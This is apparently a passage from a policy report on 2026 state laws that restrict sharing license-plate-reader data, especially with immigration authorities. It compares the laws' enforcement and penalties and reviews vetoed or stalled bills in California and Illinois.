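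If the Spokane officer helps anyway, the department is the most likely to notice, since it must keep and audit the search records. A journalist could also request those records, or the email. If the officer enters the real reason for the search, the record will show the violation. If the officer enters "stolen vehicle" and a made-up case number, someone would have to compare the entry with the department's files to discover it. The officer could face the misdemeanor charge, and the driver could sue. The charge could also apply to a Texas deputy who searched Washington's cameras, because the law covers "any person," but Texas is unlikely to send a deputy to Spokane to face the charge.

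In Hartford, section 13(d)(6) of the Connecticut act stops the exchange because a Texas agency needs a judge's warrant or a possible terrorism match to get the data. Section 13(d)(3) also forbids helping ICE. The department's logs are public, and the state's model policy must require audits at least every quarter, so someone could detect a violation sooner than in Washington. The consequences would be milder, because the driver could get a court order against the department but no damages from it, and the officer would keep a police certificate unless someone proved malice.

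The Connecticut case is much harder if the request comes from a New York officer whose department has signed the declaration. The officer can say the car is connected to a burglary and not mention ICE. As far as Hartford knows, it can then legally share the data, which the officer passes to ICE. Hartford's log would show an ordinary burglary request.

Connecticut can penalize an outside agency that misuses its data. A department that suspects misuse must tell the state's Police Officer Standards and Training Council, which decides whether the outside agency broke the rules. If it did, the council orders every police department in the state to stop sharing with that agency. The penalty is sensible because Connecticut can impose it without another state's cooperation, and a New York department near the border would not want to lose the data. But it works only if someone in Connecticut becomes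 suspicious of a search made elsewhere.

### Oregon

Oregon's law, part of a public-safety package, allows sharing with police outside the state only case by case. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) lets an agency give data relevant to a permitted police purpose to an outside government body, but not "unrestricted or ongoing access." This should rule out both National Lookup and a Border Patrol account. An Oregon officer can still run a search on behalf of a federal agency investigating a federal crime, if the search does not conflict with the state's laws against helping immigration enforcement.

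The officer must record which agency asked. Vendors must give police a monthly audit and a quarterly list of searches made on behalf of other agencies. The police must publish these within two days or have the vendor do so. If officers fill in the records honestly, Oregonians will be able to see requests from ICE without filing a records request. Ky Fireside, who served on a legislative working group on plate readers, told Nanguneri that the public, not internal investigators, had found every known misuse.

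The act is weakest on enforcement. People can sue a vendor for damages if it shares their data intentionally or through gross negligence, and anyone can ask a court to stop a vendor's violation. But the act gives no one the right to sue a police department that breaks the sharing rules, and it sets no criminal penalty. Fireside doubts that many individuals could find lawyers to take on a company. The act also requires end-to-end encryption, which should prevent anyone between the sender and recipient from reading the data, but it doesn't define the term, and Fireside fears that vendors will exploit this.

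Departments with older contracts may have another way to delay compliance. They can keep using their systems under the existing terms until renewal. The act exempts them only from its section on policies and contracts, so the limits on sharing should already apply. But it also requires them to follow the section on permitted uses without mentioning the section on sharing, and a department could argue that the omission was deliberate.

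### New Mexico

New Mexico's Senate approved its law 32 to 8, according to the ACLU of New Mexico's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act (SB 40) Passed by the Senate*. The House passed it 42 to 22, the ACLU of New Mexico announced. The law took effect on July 1. The New Mexico Legislature's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act* uses the written declaration from Illinois law but avoids the biggest gap in the Illinois ban. It forbids people and agencies to share plate data with anyone if they reasonably believe the data may serve immigration enforcement. The ban covers ICE because it is not limited to state and local recipients.

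The reasonable-belief test is a weakness, because a department that asks no questions can say it had no reason to suspect anything. The declaration helps a little, because outside police must make a promise. Departments must also report each year which out-of-state agencies searched their data, and the state's public safety department must publish the results.

The Attorney General and district attorneys can enforce the law, and a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, for each intentional violation of the sharing rules. The public safety department can also enforce it. A police agency that breaks the law may lose its right to share data, and a vendor may lose its authorization. Drivers cannot sue under the act, so much of its enforcement depends on whether a prosecutor wants to act against local police.

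### New Jersey

Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's law on March 25, along with two other immigration bills, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026). The New Jersey Legislature's *Privacy Protection Act* (2026) bars state and local bodies from sharing plate data except with a short list of recipients. Police from other jurisdictions can get the data for a criminal investigation if they certify that they will not pass it on or use it for civil immigration enforcement.

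The list makes New Jersey's rule easier to apply to federal agencies than the Illinois ban. If HSI counts as police from another jurisdiction, it must make the promise. Otherwise, it needs a judge's order or warrant, another legal exception or the driver's consent to get the data. But the promise covers only civil enforcement, so HSI could still use the data to prosecute someone for illegal re-entry.

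A broader version reached Governor Phil Murphy in January but did not become law. It would have required a judicial order before out-of-state police could receive the data, according to *New Jersey Strengthens Immigrant Protections* by RAC-NJ, a religious advocacy group. A Senate amendment of February 24 added the exception for criminal investigations, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *Statement to Senate, No. 3522* (2026). In its response, *Progress on Privacy and Immigrant Protections with More Work Ahead*, the state policy group NJPP calls continued sharing with federal agencies a key gap.

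New Jersey's Attorney General can cut off an outside agency that breaks its promise, and drivers can sue a New Jersey agency for damages if it knowingly misuses or discloses their data. Such lawsuits are difficult elsewhere because drivers rarely learn what happened to their data. In New Jersey, if a court order, warrant or federal law forces an agency to disclose someone's plate data, the agency must tell that person within 90 days, unless the notice would compromise a criminal investigation. This requirement does not cover data that an agency chooses to share with outside police, and most of the known immigration searches relied on that kind of sharing.

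### Kentucky

Kentucky's law, which took effect on July 15, addresses concern about companies selling plate data. Its sponsor, Representative John Hodgson, said they had been free to sell it to "literally anyone," including private investigators and bill collectors, according to LEX 18's *Lexington's Flock cameras face new state regulations*.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to privacy protection* generally limits storage of plate-reader data to 90 days and restricts commercial sharing, though insurers and lenders can still get data for certain purposes. It does not ban use of the data for immigration enforcement or limit sharing with out-of-state recipients. Police may share data with other law enforcement agencies to protect public safety or conduct criminal investigations, and they may use plate readers to ensure compliance with "local, state, or federal law." An officer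 who looks up a plate for ICE could reasonably argue that this wording allows the search, since immigration law is federal law.

Breaking Kentucky's rules can bring a fine of $20 to $2,000, up to a year in jail, or both. The maximum penalty is similar to Washington's, but it has little effect on immigration searches because Kentucky permits so many of them.

### Who can punish whom

| State | Sharing with outside police | Immigration limit | Who can enforce it | Main consequences |
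|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only as a judicial proceeding requires | Bans use for immigration enforcement; criminal cases slightly unclear | Prosecutors; injured people; Attorney General against vendors | Gross misdemeanor; damages; consumer-protection action |
| Connecticut | Three neighboring states and joint task forces with a declaration; others mostly with a judge's warrant | Bans civil and criminal enforcement | Attorney General against vendors; affected people; police standards council | Up to $2,500 per vendor violation; court orders; loss of access or police certification |
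| Oregon | Case by case | Bans uses that conflict with its non-cooperation laws | Individuals against vendors | Damages; court orders |
| New Mexico | With a declaration | Bans sharing if the sharer reasonably believes it may aid enforcement | Attorney General; district attorneys; public safety department | $10,000 or actual damages per intentional violation; loss of access |
| New Jersey | For criminal investigations, with a certification | Bans civil enforcement only | Attorney General; affected people | Damages; court orders; loss of access |
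| Kentucky | For public safety or criminal investigations | None | Prosecutors | Fine of up to $2,000; up to a year in jail |

The penalties deter different kinds of violations. Washington's criminal charge is the strongest deterrent to an officer who knowingly helps ICE. Connecticut's fines would do more to deter a vendor from opening a network by mistake or keeping a federal pilot secret. Of the six states, only New Mexico lets public officials seek a specific civil penalty against police departments as well as companies, but the violation must be intentional. A department that carelessly left its cameras open to other states would face the greatest legal risk from a private lawsuit in Washington, where an injured driver can seek damages without showing intent.

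### Early compliance

When Ferguson signed Washington's law, Flock said it had already begun applying parts of it, including the deletion of data after 21 days. The company also issued guidance on Oregon's law and praised the law for keeping the technology useful to police.

No prosecution, state lawsuit or private case under the Washington or Connecticut law appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance, because Connecticut's limits had been in force for only two months and Washington departments have until December 1, 2027, to adopt policies and publish their first annual reports.

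An Oregon lawsuit over data sharing concerns the state police's agreements with ICE. The plaintiffs allege that ICE uses Oregonians' data for immigration enforcement even though the agreements forbid uses that violate the state's non-cooperation laws, according to Willamette Week's *Flock Congratulates Oregon for Not Restricting Its Operations Too Much* (2026). If they are right, even a written promise obtained by the state police did not prevent such use.

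The same article cites the Oregon Law Center's finding that police around the country searched Oregon plate data for immigration agencies hundreds of times in late 2025. Nanguneri, citing the same group, dates hundreds of such searches to June 2025, before Flock began filtering immigration searches of Oregon data on July 25 that year. If Willamette Week has the date right, the filter failed to block the later searches.

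Connecticut should provide the first useful test of the new laws. Its police departments must publish their first reports by January 31, 2027, listing the number of searches, the reasons for them and every outside body that received data. The reports will include three months under the new limits.

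## Proposals that were vetoed or stalled

Legislators in 35 states had introduced nearly 100 plate-reader bills in 2026 by May, and only a small share became law. Several of the failed bills were meant to fix older laws. Officials in California and Illinois had found violations of their states' sharing limits, but the main bills to tighten those limits died.

### California's Senate Bill 274

Senator Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Riverside, wrote Senate Bill (SB) 274 to strengthen SB 34, California's 2015 law. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-274 Automated license plate recognition systems* (2025), would have required public agencies to delete plate data after 60 days unless it matched an authorized hotlist. SB 34 sets no time limit, and Cervantes said that databases often hold the records for up to five years. The change would have had little effect on departments that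 kept Flock's standard setting, which deletes data after 30 days.

The bill also had several rules on access:

- Officers would need a case number for every search, except on some task forces run by the Attorney General.
- Police could use plate data only to find vehicles or people reasonably suspected of involvement in an offense.
- New or amended contracts would have to turn off, by default, access to national databases and other agencies' access to a department's cameras.
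- Employees would need a supervisor's approval and privacy training to use the system.

The contract rule addressed the kind of access that Mountain View's police say they never approved. Departments could still have chosen to share data with other California agencies. But the rule would have applied to existing contracts only after someone changed them, so it might have taken years to cover every department.

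The case-number rule would have replaced SB 34's requirement to record the purpose of each search. That would have made searches harder for outsiders such as journalists to audit, because they would see only a number and, unlike a supervisor, could not look up the case.

The bill also did little about hotlists. It listed the National Crime Information Center among the authorized sources, without excluding ICE's "Immigration Violator" file.

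The state's Department of Justice would have run random annual audits to check whether agencies had a privacy policy and followed it, but only if the legislature paid for them.

The privacy group S.T.O.P. supported the bill, arguing that police intelligence centers routinely help ICE get plate data and that police who share it illegally face no consequences. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 274* lists only one other supporter, the California Public Defenders Association. S.T.O.P. expected the bill to hold police accountable, but the final text added audits and no new penalties. Cervantes described a ban on immigration uses that the final text does not contain.

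More than 20 police groups opposed the bill, arguing that nobody can know in advance which records will become evidence. EFF is also listed as an opponent, without a stated reason. It may have thought the bill was too weak.

The Senate passed SB 274 by 28 to 6. The bill needed 41 votes in the Assembly and passed there by 41 to 29.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 1, 2025, two days before the state sued El Cajon. His veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), lists four main objections.

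Newsom wrote that police working on a cold case might not realize they need plate data until more than 60 days after a camera recorded it. This is true, but the same objection applies to a limit of two years or ten. Its importance is also hard to judge, because opponents gave lawmakers no figures on how many older cases police had solved with such data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1013 (Cervantes)* (2026).

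Newsom's objection about sharing is weaker. He worried that police might lose track of a highway shooter who crossed jurisdictions. But departments could have set up sharing with other California agencies in advance, and the Attorney General had already interpreted SB 34 to bar sharing with Nevada or Arizona.

Newsom was right that the bill would have stopped police from using plate data to find missing people. It allowed searches only for people and vehicles suspected of involvement in an offense, even though the hotlists it authorized included alerts for missing children. This looks like a drafting mistake that lawmakers could easily have fixed.

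The last objection was cost. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the audits to cost the state's Department of Justice in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, because the department thought it would have to visit every agency annually. The state might also have had to reimburse local police for complying. But the bill made the audits depend on funding in the budget, so Newsom could have signed it and left them unfunded.

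LegiScan's *CA SB274* records that the veto stood on March 2, 2026. An override requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate originally passed the bill with enough votes to override a veto, but the Assembly was 13 votes short.

### The 2026 successor, SB 1013

Cervantes tried again with SB 1013, which passed the Senate 28 to 9. As of July 2026, it allowed searches for missing people and cut the retention limit to 30 days. The privacy committee's analysis says the new bill addressed Newsom's concern about cost by making the audits depend on funding, but SB 274 had the same condition.

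In August lawmakers replaced deletion with archiving. The last version, dated August 27 and summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1013* (2026), would have required agencies to archive most plate data held for more than 60 days and get a warrant to search the archive. This rule would have started in 2028, and the audits no earlier than October 2029. Lawmakers also replaced the case number with a specific, plain-language statement of purpose, which would have been more useful to outside auditors, provided officers told the truth.

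The bill lost some support among privacy advocates because of the archiving amendment. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice praised the bill's limits on national sharing but opposed it because it set no date for destroying archived data. He argued that stored records are exposed to future governments, hackers and subpoenas, and that deleting them removes the risk.

Hofer is right that deletion protects drivers better, but the amended bill was still stricter than current law, which lets police search years of data without a warrant. Departments that delete data after 30 days or less could also have continued to do so, because the archiving rule applied only to data they still held after 60 days.

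The bill never reached an Assembly vote. CalMatters reported that Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who had voted for SB 274, stopped the bill on August 31, the last day of the session. CalMatters gave no reason and wrote that the bill died "under mysterious circumstances." It counted this as the fifth failed attempt since 2022 to regulate plate readers in California.

### Illinois's House Bill 5151

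House Bill 5151 and its Senate companion, SB 3816, would go much further than either California bill. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), the text of the House bill, police could use plate readers only in cases involving:

- a missing person
- a stolen vehicle
- a hit-and-run crash
- an outstanding felony warrant
- a "forcible felony," such as murder, kidnapping or armed robbery

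They would have to delete other plate data within three days, with exceptions for evidence and court orders. Ordinary retail theft is not on the list.

Much of the bill responds to weaknesses in section 2-130, the current law, and to the way Flock's network operated in 2025.

| Weakness | What HB 5151 would do |
|---|---|
| The ban names only state and local recipients | Bar sharing with federal agencies and other states without a criminal warrant based on probable cause |
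| A police department could open its cameras nationally by ticking a box | Require new and updated contracts to turn off national and outside access by default |
| Flock could let CBP onto the network without telling customers | Forbid vendors to give federal agencies data without a criminal warrant |
| Officers can give vague search reasons | Require a record of each search with the user's name, the purpose and a linked justification |
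| Nobody has to check whether outside police keep their written declarations | Make departments report declarations and known breaches each year, and make the Secretary of State publish a summary |
| The law sets no penalties | Create penalties for officers, departments and vendors |
| The law gives drivers no right to sue | Allow lawsuits for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one |

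The warrant rule is the bill's most important provision for immigration searches because deportation is a civil process. The bill also bans using plate data for immigration enforcement, so an Illinois officer could not run the search instead.

The reports would show how many agencies and other bodies in the state have plate readers. The ACLU of Illinois' *Support HB 5151* estimates that 258 may have them, but notes that the exact number is unknown because nobody has to report it. The estimate is well below the Chicago Sun-Times' count for Flock alone.

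A department that broke the rules would lose the use of its plate readers for three months after the first offense and six months after each further one. A department could also sue its vendor for $10,000 for each illegal search. At that rate, the 262 immigration-related searches of Mount Prospect's data would come to $2.62 million. But the village would have had to show that Flock was at fault, and its own police had switched on National Lookup.

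It is less clear whether the criminal penalty would apply to an officer who looks up a plate for ICE. An officer would commit official misconduct by intentionally failing "to perform any act required by this Act," and doing something the bill forbids is not quite the same as failing to do something it requires. Intentional violations of the bill's main rules would, however, be grounds for dismissal.

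Records indicate that a Naperville police officer tracked plates for private reasons hundreds of times in the summer of 2025. The officer's lawyer argued that "there is no law to have been broken," as quoted by Capitol Fax. Lawmakers could weaken that defense by making the forbidden search itself a crime, as Washington did.

The bill has other problems. It would take effect immediately, but departments that already had cameras would have to hold a public presentation before the effective date or stop using the cameras until they held one. It also appears to require a written declaration from Illinois police before they request each other's data, although current law requires one only from police outside the state.

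Another provision would let Illinois police track vehicles used by federal agencies and other states' officials, to investigate whether they were monitoring protests or enforcing immigration law without a judge's order. A court could find that the provision discriminates against the federal government because it singles out federal agents for surveillance, though its appeal is understandable after CBP's undisclosed access to Illinois cameras.

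HB 5151 passed the House Executive Committee 8 to 4 on March 25, 2026. Ann Williams, the lead House sponsor of the current law, signed on as a co-sponsor on April 14. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5151* (2026), the House sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on April 17 without a floor vote. It was still there in late September. Neither HB 5151 nor SB 3816 appears to have become law by early December.

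### SB 3257, a longer retention limit

Senator Laura Murphy introduced a third Illinois bill in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3257* (2026) would let police keep plate data for five years, about 600 times as long as HB 5151's basic limit. It would amend section 2-130 but leave that section's sharing rules in place, so it would not settle whether CBP may have the data.

Departments would archive the data after 90 days. Officers could then use it only to investigate felonies or police misconduct, with written approval from the agency head or a designee. Police outside Illinois could not search the archive. Section 2-130 has no retention limit, so this would formally be a restriction, but it could encourage departments that now delete most data after 30 days to keep it much longer.

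The two bills also define a plate reader differently. SB 3257 covers cameras and camera systems on police vehicles or in fixed locations. HB 5151 also covers software, phone apps and portable cameras, as well as details derived from the images, such as a car's make and color. HB 5151's broader definition is a better fit for Flock's searches by vehicle description.

SB 3257 does not appear to have become law either.

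### Two model bills

Two organizations published model laws in February 2026 that would lead states in nearly opposite directions. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) shares several passages with HB 5151. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (LAPPA) published the *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026). The White House's drug policy office funded the LAPPA act, and the named members of its working group include a New Jersey State Police captain and people from regional law enforcement programs.

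| | ACLU | LAPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | In-state agencies may receive data if they agree not to pass it on; no outside agency may search the system directly | Police in other states and federal agencies may receive data and search the system if they follow the act |
| Retention | 48 hours, with exceptions such as evidence | Left for each state to choose |
| Warrants | Out-of-state recipients need a warrant or other court order; police need a warrant for privately collected data | Police need no warrant to search or share; private owners may volunteer data, but police need a warrant to compel them |
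| Enforcement | Lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000; a ban on illegally obtained evidence in state proceedings | Independent audits, normally every two years; the attorney general can suspend an agency's use; civil and criminal penalties |

The ACLU's proposed ban on direct access would affect Flock most. Departments could still answer each other's requests, but they could no longer give thousands of agencies direct access to their camera data. The bill does not mention immigration, but it would still cover immigration searches, because ICE would have to go to court for the data whatever its purpose.

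Under LAPPA's act, Border Patrol's access in 2025 could have been legal if each department had signed a data-sharing agreement. The act limits lookups in criminal investigations to cases with reasonable suspicion of a crime, which should rule out a search for someone who has only overstayed a visa. But it lets police "receive and respond to alerts," and its authorized hotlists include the National Crime Information Center and "Department of Homeland Security watch lists," so a local officer could act on an ICE entry in a civil case. The act cites California's vetoed SB 274 as the source for its definition of a hotlist, but the mention of Homeland Security was not in that bill.

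LAPPA left the retention period blank because state limits range from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama. That makes the act easier for legislators to adopt, but it avoids the issue that most divided them in California.

### Why the bills failed

Police opposition is the clearest common factor among the failed California proposals. *'Don't Flock me'* (Sabalow, 2026) reports that at least 39 police agencies and unions opposed SB 1013. After the bill failed, Cory Salzillo of the state sheriffs' association told CalMatters that the group had feared it would make plate data less useful for solving crimes and finding missing people.

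Police have good examples of the cameras' value, but these are much stronger arguments for having cameras than against the bill. Berkeley's police reported that plate readers had contributed to 58 arrests and the recovery of 37 stolen vehicles. In Tustin, detectives investigating a woman's killing in May 2026 used the cameras to rule out her ex-husband and find a former boyfriend, whom they arrested at the Mexican border within a weekend. A 30-day limit would not have affected that arrest.

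The League of California Cities, a parking association, and the Security Industry Association opposed SB 1013 unless lawmakers amended it. Later versions exempted more parking and transportation uses, but police still wanted to keep old data, while privacy groups wanted it deleted. Archiving the data was an attempt at compromise, but the sheriffs still opposed the bill, and Secure Justice turned against it.

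The reasons HB 5151 stalled in Illinois are harder to establish because the House never debated it on the floor. Its chief sponsor, Representative Nicolle Grasse, has said that plate readers offer "great benefit" but also carry risk and responsibility. The bill would require most data to be deleted after three days and end its use for many ordinary crimes, so police have obvious reasons to dislike it.

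After SB 1013 died, Cervantes said she would keep working on the issue in 2027. Newsom's term ends in January, so a new governor would decide whether to sign the next bill.
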